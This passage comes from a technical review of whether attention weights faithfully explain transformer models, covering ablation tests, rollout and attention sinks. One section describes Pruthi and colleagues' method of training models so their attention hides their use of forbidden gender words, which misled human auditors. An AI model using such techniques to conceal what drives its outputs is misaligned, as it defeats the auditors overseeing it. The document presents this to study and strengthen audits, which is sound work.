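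More generally, they proved that, under certain assumptions about the first layer, matched pairs must cancel in an optimal model. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including some that are nearly random. In practice, models with equal weights also reached more than 99% accuracy.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. All reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most did not attend in the expected way. On one test string, the sum of squared differences between two models' attention grids averaged 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for random grids. Replacing the first layer with a fixed code for type and depth reduced the average to 0.24, so a more constrained design can make the patterns far more consistent.

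The attention patterns did not show how well a model had learned the rule either. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, models were less accurate the further their bracket pairs were from cancelling out. Accuracy on long strings improved when training penalized models for changing their predictions after a balanced set of brackets was added at the start. Whether pairs cancel depends on the values as well as the attention weights, and an attention heatmap shows only the weights.

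Wen and colleagues conclude that attention can be unfaithful because equal weights reflect nothing about the structure of brackets. This conflates what the head did with how the whole model solves the task. Equal weights accurately show that the head averaged everything, and the model selected the right bracket through cancellation and in the feed-forward network. Their results show that we can't infer the whole model's method from a heatmap. They also refute a stronger version of uniqueness, that any model good at a task will attend in much the same way.

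Language models show a milder version of this variation. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times per design, changing only the random seed. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another run that had the most similar attention grids. On a scale where 1 means the grids match, the average similarity in an eight-layer model was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. It fell further as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps parameters from growing too large, made the heads noticeably more consistent. The residual stream varied less than the heads.

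What attention heads do may vary less between training runs than where they form. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads in several Pythia models usually formed after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied with the random seed. A description of head 3 in layer 4 therefore applies to one trained model. This limits how far the explanation generalises but does not make it wrong for that model.

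### Weights trained to hide what a model uses

An audit differs from the cases so far because whoever trained the model may want the explanation to mislead. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested how easily a developer could arrange this. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

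$$-\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

Here $m$ is the total attention weight on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when $m = 0$ and grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1. It applies only to attention on these words, so the model can still use them in other ways.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and words such as "she" and "Ms." were forbidden. The researchers had removed most female surgeons and most male non-surgeons from the data to encourage models to rely on gender. In another task, each film review came with a random sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was forbidden, so the models had nothing useful to attend to. The table gives results for recurrent models under the stronger of two penalties.

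| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary model: accuracy (attention on them) | Penalised model: accuracy (attention on them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| Gender of a person in a biography | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.01%) |
| Sentiment of a review | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
| Admission from a reference letter | 74.7% | 77.5% (4.9%) | 74.2% (under 0.01%) |

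On the first two tasks, hiding the words did not reduce accuracy. The penalised models were far more accurate on gender than a model without the pronouns could be, so they must still have used them. On sentiment, the recurrent model's accuracy fell by 16 points. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it was too small to learn both to classify and to hide. On reference letters, where the forbidden words were the student's rank and percentile, the penalised recurrent model lost the whole benefit of those words. BERT, a much larger model, managed both tasks. Its accuracy on sentiment was 90.6% with the penalty and 90.8% without it.

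The models still used the forbidden words, despite the small weights on them, in at least two ways. Recurrent models passed the information to neighbouring hidden states before the attention step. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, the recurrent gender classifier still got over 99% of cases right. A simpler model, which applies attention directly to word vectors, fell to about 50% in the same test. Its vectors for the forbidden words had become much larger, which offset their small weights. Looking at contributions instead of weights could reveal that the simpler model used these words, but not that the recurrent one did.

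The penalised model's weights also deceived people. Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies with highlighted words and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the predictions when shown the ordinary model's weights and for none when shown the penalised model's, although that model was just as biased. They rated its highlights 2.67 out of 4 for how well they showed what drove the predictions, close to the ordinary model's 3.00. The weights of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary also concealed gender but scored only 1.00, because they usually fell on a single uninformative word.

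Unlike Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, these are weights that a working model computes and an auditor would see. They show that a word with almost no weight can still influence the prediction, so an auditor who can't verify how the developer trained a model can't use attention heatmaps to clear it. They don't show that ordinary training hides anything. The ordinary model put half its weight on the gender words, and its heatmaps led people to suspect the bias. A heatmap can therefore give an auditor a reason to investigate a model, but to clear it, the auditor has to change "Ms." to "Mr." in the biographies and see whether the predictions change.

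## Do large weights mark the inputs the output depends on?

Choosing the inputs with the largest attention weights is usually a better way to find the inputs that matter than choosing at random, though how much better varies a great deal between models. Researchers have tested this by removing heavily weighted inputs and checking whether the output changes more than when they remove other inputs, much as an auditor might change "Ms." to "Mr." in a biography to see whether a prediction depends on that word. Multiplying each weight by a gradient often works better than using the weight alone.

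### Removing the most heavily weighted inputs

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, trained 24 text classifiers on four datasets. On one dataset, the models assigned each Yahoo Answers question to one of ten topics. On the other three, they predicted a review's rating, with ten possible ratings for IMDB films and five for Amazon products and Yelp businesses. Half of the models were hierarchical, applying attention to the words in each sentence and then to the resulting sentence vectors, while the other half applied attention once, to all the words in the text. Serrano and Smith trained each design on each dataset with a recurrent encoder, with an encoder that mixes only nearby words, and with no encoder.

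To remove an item, Serrano and Smith set its weight in the last attention layer to zero, scaled up the other weights so that they summed to 1 again, and reran the final layer. If the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, removing the first item leaves 0.73 and 0.27. Without rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. The removal comes after the encoder, so it tests only whether the output depends on the heavily weighted vectors, not whether it depends on the words at those positions. Serrano and Smith regard this as the lowest standard attention should meet.

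The table shows how often removing a single sentence changed the prediction of a hierarchical model.

| Texts | Recurrent encoder: largest weight | Recurrent encoder: random other sentence | No encoder: largest weight | No encoder: random other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 9.2% | 1.8% | 20.7% | 6.2% |
| IMDB reviews | 14.4% | 3.6% | 41.4% | 9.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 10.3% | 5.4% | 39.6% | 19.8% |
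| Yelp reviews | 10.4% | 3.4% | 26.4% | 13.6% |

In every case, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the prediction more often than removing a random one. But in the models with a recurrent encoder, removing it left the prediction unchanged at least 85% of the time, although the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. Even when the largest weight exceeded the random sentence's weight by 0.4, removing either sentence often had nearly the same effect on the predicted probabilities.

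A short calculation helps to explain this. Let $z$ be the weighted average, $h_i$ the vector of the removed item and $a_i$ its weight. After rescaling, the average changes by

$$z' - z = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(z - h_i)$$

A larger weight makes the first factor larger. The second factor, the difference between the average and the removed vector, is small when the other items carry the same information. In a question about basketball, several sentences may each identify the topic as sports, so removing one barely changes the average. Serrano and Smith suggest that such redundancy explains part of their result.

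They also removed items one after another, starting with the largest weight, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with three other rankings: random order, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention often needed fewer removals than the random ranking. But in 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did.

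Attention did better at finding a single important item. Serrano and Smith report that in 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest weight changed more predictions than removing the item with the largest gradient. The gradient's advantage must therefore come mostly from texts where both rankings needed several removals. The product of weight and gradient beat attention on single items too, in all 24 models. In one Amazon model, removing the top item by weight changed 8% of predictions, while removing the top item by the product changed 35%. This fits the formula, because the product combines the weight with a measure of how the vector affects the output.

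Many predictions did not change until a large share of the items had been removed. In the models that applied attention to all the words at once, a text could have hundreds of items, so even a perfect ranking might give an explanation too long to be useful. All the models were classifiers with an older form of attention, and Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer. They note that their measure would be too coarse for a language model, where almost any removal might change the predicted next word.

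### Inputs that count against the prediction

Removing an input can also make a model more confident in its prediction. Attention weights can't show this because, like the tissue heatmaps, they have no sign to distinguish inputs that raise the model's confidence from those that lower it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. For each prediction $\hat y$, they took the input $x^*$ to which an explanation gave the largest score, positive or negative, and removed it:

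$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

Here $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the explanation gives $x^*$ a positive score, removing $x^*$ should lower the confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive. The wrong sign counts as a violation. Liu and colleagues ran this test on nine datasets and eight model designs, and averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

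| Score given to each input | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In 28–40% of cases, the input with the largest attention weight lowered the model's confidence. One Yelp review contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model classified it as negative. Attention could only give both phrases positive weights, although they affected the prediction in opposite directions.

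The middle rows of the table show two separate problems with raw weights. Multiplying the weights by the sign of the gradient keeps the same input at the top and changes only the direction of the effect attributed to it. Multiplying them by the size of the gradient keeps every score positive but can put a different input at the top. Each change reduced the violations, so raw weights lack a sign and often rank the wrong input first. Multiplying by the full gradient fixed nearly all of the violations on these datasets.

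One weakness of the test is that it counts only the direction of a change. A rise in confidence of 0.001 counts as a violation just as a rise of 0.5 does, so some violations may involve inputs that hardly mattered. But other common tests can fail to detect the problem at all. On two models that answer questions about images, raw attention had violation rates of about 40% and still scored well on measures that remove or keep many inputs at once. Liu and colleagues think these measures obscure an error about the top input because they average over many other inputs.

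Gradient methods weren't reliable on every model either. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4% on one image-question model and 23% on one of the simpler classifiers.

### Small weights with large effects

Two studies from 2026 compare attention weights with the results of interventions inside transformers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) uses a task from number theory. The model classifies elliptic curves, which are equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, by whether their rank is 0 or 1. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in fractions, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The input is a list of 128 numbers. Those at prime positions come from counting the curve's solutions modulo that prime, and they determine all the other numbers. A two-layer transformer learned to classify more than 99% of the curves correctly.

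Attention was broadly sensible in the 50 such models Konda trained, with 198 of the 200 first-layer heads giving more weight to prime positions than to the others. To measure which positions mattered most in one representative model, Konda used activation patching, copying the residual stream at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve. On a scale where 1 means the output moves all the way to the rank-0 result, position 31 had the largest effect, at 0.034. In the head whose weights Konda lists, position 31 received less than 0.01 of the attention. Position 11 received 0.101, the most of any position listed, but its effect was below 0.01 and outside the top ten. Position 13 was high on both measures, with a weight of 0.095 and an effect of 0.031.

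This is weaker evidence against attention weights than it first appears. The weights come from one of eight heads, and the other heads might attend more to position 31, although positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers. No single position moved the output by more than 3.4% of the full distance, so the ranking of positions by effect depends on small differences.

The patching result for position 11 is also puzzling in itself. Konda found that the neuron that best separates the two ranks weights the primes almost exactly in proportion to $\log p / p$, as a classical formula does. That formula gives 11 about twice the weight of 31. Other neurons contribute too, but it isn't clear that patching is right about position 11 and attention is wrong.

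In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested attention weights over depth instead of over tokens. The model he used has 600 million parameters and Attention Residuals, so each layer reads a softmax-weighted mixture of earlier outputs (its sources) instead of their sum. Each of 200 prompts contained a list of key-value pairs, and the model had to give the value of one key, with four possible answers. Javadov removed one group of sources at a time by setting its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. The table gives each group's average weight and how much removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer.

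| Source | Attention layers: weight | Attention layers: effect | Feed-forward layers: weight | Feed-forward layers: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current block of layers | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

In the feed-forward layers, the original token vectors had less than half the weight of the current block, but removing them did five times as much damage. The last completed block had about 9% of the weight in both kinds of layer, and removing it had no detectable effect. When Javadov removed the token vectors from both kinds of layer, accuracy fell from 54% to 23.5%, about what guessing would give.

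Averaging may cause part of this mismatch. The weights in the table are averages over correctly answered prompts, measured only at the final answer token. Almost all of the token vectors' effect, however, came from the first third of the layers. A source can be essential in a few early layers and still have a modest average weight, especially since a change to an early layer affects every later layer.

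For comparison, Javadov used an ordinary model of the same size that had been trained with plain sums. He ran it through the same code with depth weights set by a formula, under which the current block always receives

$$\frac{e^3}{S-1+e^3}$$

where $S$ is the number of sources. That is 0.95 with two sources and 0.74 with eight, and it averaged 0.84. These weights are the same for every text, so they reveal nothing about how the model handles a particular prompt.

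In this control model, the weights still matched the broad pattern of effects. Removing the current block cut accuracy from 56% to 30.5%, and removing any other group made almost no difference. A weight can therefore predict an effect without reflecting a learned choice. The match was imperfect, because the current block had the same weight in both kinds of layer but more than three times the effect in the feed-forward layers.

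The control shows that the varied pattern in the trained model isn't simply a product of the test. But Javadov compared only one model of each kind, on an artificial task that both got right little more than half the time. He also notes that removing a source tests whether the model relies on it, not whether the source contains useful information. The last completed block may carry information that the model can get elsewhere when that block is removed.

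### Heads whose weights do predict the output

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from studies that treat heads separately. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy facts out of long texts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must find a short answer hidden in a long, irrelevant text. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, a head retrieves a token if, when the model writes that token, the head's largest weight is on the same token in the hidden answer. The head's score is the fraction of the answer's tokens it retrieves, so a head that retrieves six of ten tokens scores 0.6 on that test.

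When a head with a high score (a retrieval head) puts most of its weight on a word in the hidden answer, the model is likely to write that word next. Wu and colleagues found that versions of a model trained further on long texts or for chat used the same retrieval heads as the original. They also argue that some methods of compressing a long context make models less factual by disabling these heads, which suggests that the output depends on them.

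The score only measures how often attention and output coincide, and researchers use that score to identify retrieval heads. So these heads show that large weights can mark what a model copies, but not that a large weight in an arbitrary head does. The test also uses answers that the model can copy word for word, so it provides little evidence about answers that the model has to infer.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to use all the heads without trusting them equally. Their method predicts what would happen if the model could not see a given part of the prompt. It gives part $i$ the score

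$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(i)$$

where $A_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to that part while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{lh}$ is a trained coefficient for the head. The attention weights change with every input, but the coefficients stay fixed once trained for a given model. This is learned fixed selection applied to heads.

To train the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, blocking attention to a random half of the tokens each time. They recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted these changes as well as possible. This training takes 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half as long as one run.

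In one example, a model is asked for the shortest field goal that Neil Rackers kicked in a football match. It answers 21 yards and adds that his three goals were from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attends to those three numbers in the match report, while others attend to words that seem unrelated. Averaging attention across all the heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. The trained coefficients give high scores to the relevant words, much as 256 ablations of the prompt do.

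Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model. They removed the five highest-scoring parts of each prompt and measured how much less probable the answer became. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. The method consistently beat average attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as fitting a new model to at least 32 ablations of each prompt. Coefficients trained on general examples worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

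Some questions in the HotpotQA dataset need facts from two passages among many distracting ones. Keeping only the passages with the highest scores improved the models' answers more than choosing passages by average attention did.

These results show that attention weights in large language models contain much information about what the output depends on. But two features of the design favour attention. The ablations block attention, so they measure the kind of change that attention weights are best suited to predict. The method also adds up the effects of separate parts, so it can't fully represent redundancy, such as a fact that appears twice in the prompt.

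*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to models that reason about images. It uses each head's attention to an image region to predict the effect of blocking that region. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this means 1,152 numbers per region. The training data include only cases the model answered correctly, so the predictions may be less reliable when the model is wrong.

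*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that vision-language models can attend to the image region that contains the evidence and still give the wrong answer. In these cases, attention falls on what the model should have used, but this doesn't show whether the wrong answer depended on that region. One could test that by blocking the region and checking whether the answer changes.

### When a weight predicts an effect

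The removal formula suggests why weights predict an input's effect in some cases and not in others. The effect depends on both the input's weight and what its vector does to the output. Weights alone predict effects well when what the vectors do to the output varies little between inputs. This is nearly true of a retrieval head, because it copies whatever it attends to. Otherwise, the vector's contribution has to be measured too. A gradient does this for a single input, and Cohen-Wang's coefficients do it on average for each head.

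The vector at a position must also still mainly represent the input at that position, and mixing between positions weakens this link. In Serrano and Smith's models, it took many removals to change a prediction when a recurrent encoder spread information across the whole text. It took far fewer with an encoder that mixes only nearby words, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention was also about as good as ranking by gradient, or better. Liu and colleagues cite work by Mohankumar and colleagues that points to a related cause. Recurrent encoders can produce very similar hidden states, and moving weight between such states changes little.

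Depth has a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues added layers to their classifiers, almost every explanation method gave the wrong sign more often. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, found the same pattern in transformers that forecast several time series at once. They used synthetic data, so they knew which past values of which variables influenced each new value, and tried to recover these influences from the trained models. In one-layer transformers, they could recover them fairly accurately from attention weights, which largely agreed with layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the more faithful methods on tissue slides. In deep transformers, the weights contained little information about the influences, but relevance propagation still worked well.

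The deep models did the task at least as well as the shallow ones. On data with complex or long-range influences, relevance propagation recovered the true structure more accurately from the deep models than from the shallow ones. Adding layers thus improved the model but made its attention weights less informative. This experiment compares the weights with the process that generated the data, not with ablations of the model, so it tests what the model depends on only to the extent that the model learned the right influences.

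Attention can be useful even in deep models. The language models that Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied are all deep, and averaging the heads worked reasonably well for some and badly for others. Combining the heads with trained coefficients worked well even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the average did poorly. A large weight in a deep model is therefore useful evidence mainly when someone has checked that head against interventions.

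Attention to the prompt can miss influence that passes through text the model has already generated. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this for answers that a model works out in steps. Suppose 80% of the influence on a model's conclusion comes from a sentence the model has just written and 20% comes from fact B in the prompt. Suppose also that the sentence depends entirely on fact A, which is in the prompt too. A method that considers only direct links from the conclusion to the prompt attributes nothing to A. Following the links through the intermediate sentence attributes 80% to A and 20% to B.

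Walker and Ewetz build a graph of all such links and estimate the strength of each with attention or another method. Their graphs improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero to keep the totals stable, so the graph can't show when part of the prompt counted against the conclusion.

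## Does attending to a position mean using the token there?

A head can place most of its attention weight on a word and still output almost no information from it. The vector at that position may add little to the head's output, or it may mostly carry information from other words.

### Weight times value

If the earlier weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 are applied to values of 0.1, 3 and 1, the contributions are 0.067, 0.72 and 0.09, for an output of about 0.88. The second token supplies about 82% of the output with about a quarter of the weight. The first token has two thirds of the weight but contributes less than the third token.

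In a real head the values are vectors, so comparing contributions requires a measure of size. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use the length, or norm, of what each position adds to the output:

$$\text{size of contribution} = \lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $f$ applies the head's value and output matrices, so it is the OV circuit plus a constant.

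Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia, each made of two paragraphs, both followed by a separator marker. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. When the weight was multiplied by the vector's length, the separators' contributions were generally small. This explains why changing BERT's large weights on separators hardly affects its predictions of hidden words, as Clark and colleagues had found. It also supports Clark's suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add.

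BERT also gives common words less influence, mostly through their transformed vectors. These vectors were shorter for more common words (a rank correlation of 0.75), while average attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency. The trained matrices therefore help distinguish informative words from uninformative ones in a way the attention weights don't show.

The measure also improved word alignment in a German-to-English translator. Earlier researchers had matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight, but the matches were noisy. Using the largest norm instead gave more accurate matches.

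Norms measure length but not direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both count as large contributions even though they cancel in the sum. For ordinary words, correcting for vector length also often changes little. Within a typical BERT head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was about 22% of their mean, so a tenfold difference in weight usually remains a large difference in contribution.

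### Tracing weights back to the input

Even a large contribution from a position can carry information from words at other positions. The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" read information about Zambia that an earlier head had stored at "a". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the original tokens.

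The simpler one, attention rollout, starts from the residual stream. If $V_l$ holds the vectors at layer $l$ and $W_l$ the attention weights averaged over heads, then, ignoring the value matrices and feed-forward layers,

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_l V_l = (W_l + I)\,V_l$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents what each position keeps of its own vector. Each row of $W_l + I$ sums to 2, so halving it gives proportions. Multiplying these matrices layer by layer gives the rollout:

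$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \tilde A_l = A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}$$

Each entry of the product adds up the sizes of all the paths from an input token to a later position. The size of a path is found by multiplying the proportions along it.

In this example, a model reads "the key to the cabinets" and uses the vector at a marker to decide whether the next verb is singular or plural. The weights are invented, and the other words are left out. In layer 1, the position of "cabinets" gives 0.8 of its attention to "key" and 0.2 to itself, while "key" and the marker attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the marker gives 0.9 to "cabinets" and 0.1 to "key". A heatmap of layer 2 would suggest that the model relied on the wrong noun.

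After layer 1, rollout treats the vector at "cabinets" as 0.4 "key" and 0.6 "cabinets". In layer 2, the marker takes 0.05 from the position of "key", 0.45 from the position of "cabinets" and 0.5 from itself. Its shares of the original tokens are therefore

$$\text{key: } 0.05 + 0.45\times 0.4 = 0.23, \qquad \text{cabinets: } 0.45 \times 0.6 = 0.27, \qquad \text{marker: } 0.5$$

"Cabinets" had nine times the weight of "key" in layer 2, but the two nouns now have almost equal shares.

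The other method, attention flow, treats the same proportions as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could flow from each input token to the marker. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From "key", 0.05 can flow directly and 0.4 through "cabinets", for a total of 0.45. The total from "cabinets" is also 0.45. Flow is calculated separately for each token, so the totals needn't sum to 1.

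Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown word" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the marker's attention at each layer.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
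| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both methods were much better than raw weights in the later layers, where mixing is greatest. But the raw weights of layer 1 alone did almost as well as a rollout through all six layers. On a model that classifies film reviews, no method had a correlation above 0.14 with gradients at any layer reported.

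Rollout also depends heavily on the assumption that each position keeps half of its old vector. Kobayashi and colleagues later measured this in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), and found that other positions supply considerably less than half of each new vector. Changing the assumed share in the example changes the answer:

| Share of each new vector from attention | Key | Cabinets | Marker |
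|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing kept) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The attention weights are the same in every row, but the share for "key" goes from more than four times the share for "cabinets" to about a third of it.

Rollout doesn't use the model's output either, so it gives the same map whichever answer one asks about. In an image of two dogs that Mondal and Jagtap describe, rollout highlights both, while Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation method picks out the dog that matches the chosen class. In generative language models, the masks let every later token attend to the first ones, which biases both rollout and flow towards the start of the text unless one corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and compared it with a method that suppresses attention to each token and measures how the output changes.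 On a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1 and the suppression method 73.7. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout only to describe how attention could pass information along, not as an exact account of the hidden states.

Value zeroing replaces some of these assumptions with an intervention. Mohebbi and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), and *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applies it as follows:

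1. Set one token's value vector to zero in a layer, leaving the attention weights as they are.
2. Recompute the vector for the target word.
3. Measure the cosine distance between the new vector and the original one.
4. Repeat for every token, and scale the distances so that they sum to 1.

Zeroing a token's value leaves the other tokens' attention weights unchanged, whereas deleting the token would increase them, so the score measures only the loss of what that position supplied. The score reflects the value's direction and how much the residual stream already contained. Mohebbi and colleagues found that the method did better than earlier measures in three kinds of test on text encoders, though they caution that nobody has a true record of what happens inside a model to compare it with. Within one layer, the method still credits a position rather than the original word. In the example, zeroing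 "cabinets" in layer 2 would also remove the information about "key" stored at that position.

### Attention sinks

In language models, the largest weights often fall on a token that contributes almost nothing. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token of a text receives 52% of all attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). That token may be an ordinary word or a marker that opens every text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

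Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to read endless text while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out of storage, and then perplexity rose by orders of magnitude (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). Keeping four initial tokens in storage fixed the problem, although they carried almost no meaning.

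Xiao's explanation is that a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can see them. Suppose the first token always scores 5 and has a value vector near zero, and 20 other tokens score 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.88, so the head adds little to the residual stream. If one of the other tokens becomes a good match and scores 9, that token gets a weight of 0.98 and the head mostly copies its value. Without the first token, the 20 other tokens would get 0.05 each when none of them matches, and the head would add the average of their values to the stream.

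Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's key acts like a constant bias on the attention scores, and that its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens.

A sink therefore works as a gate. If the first token has weight $a_0$ and a value of zero, then

$$\sum_{j\ge 1} a_j v_j = (1-a_0)\sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{a_j}{1-a_0}\, v_j, \qquad 1-a_0 = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j\ge 1} e^{s_j} - s_0\Big)$$

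The sum on the right of the first equation is ordinary attention over the other tokens, and $1-a_0$ scales all of it. In the example, this factor is 0.12 when nothing matches and 0.98 when something does. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form for ordinary attention, where it is approximate because the first token's value isn't exactly zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the form is exact when designers instead add a trained constant to the softmax denominator, with no token or value attached. Either way, the gate changes the size of the head's output but not the proportions among the other tokens.

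### Why models form sinks

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head's output is large in the first case and very small in the second.

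They argue that models need many heads to stay inactive in this way because attention keeps mixing the tokens' vectors. After enough layers, or over a long enough text, the vectors can become too alike to be useful. Their proof bounds how much a small change to one token can affect another by summing over the paths between them, much as rollout does, and attention to a sink reduces the weight on those paths.

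The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the opening marker an average weight above 0.8. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the texts got longer.

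In a more direct test, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker. Removing the marker may also damage the model in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. In one of their small models, which had always seen an opening marker in training, removing it eliminated the sinks but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model that never saw the marker in training formed a sink on whatever token came first.

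How much attention the first token receives also depends on what the model is trained to do. Rizwan and colleagues trained tiny models of about a million parameters to look up a value in a list. When the models also had to predict the next token at every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention on average. When they only had to give the final answer, it received 4.9%. Both kinds of model found the value about equally often. This fits Xiao's account, since a model that has to produce output at every position will often have heads with nothing to contribute. However, Rizwan and colleagues trained only three models of each kind, and the first-token share ranged from 9% to 46% among those that predicted every token.

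No single mechanism produces every sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the components that create the sink in GPT-2 and notes that models lacking any one of them still have sinks. In language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words, sinks shift or disappear during generation. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking these sinks does little harm.

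### Registers and sinks that do contribute

Vision transformers also have sinks, which can make their attention heatmaps misleading. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examines image patches with unusually large vectors. These patches tend to be redundant parts of the picture, and the model uses their positions for internal computation. A bright patch of sky in an attention map may therefore mean the model is storing something there, rather than that the sky affected its answer.

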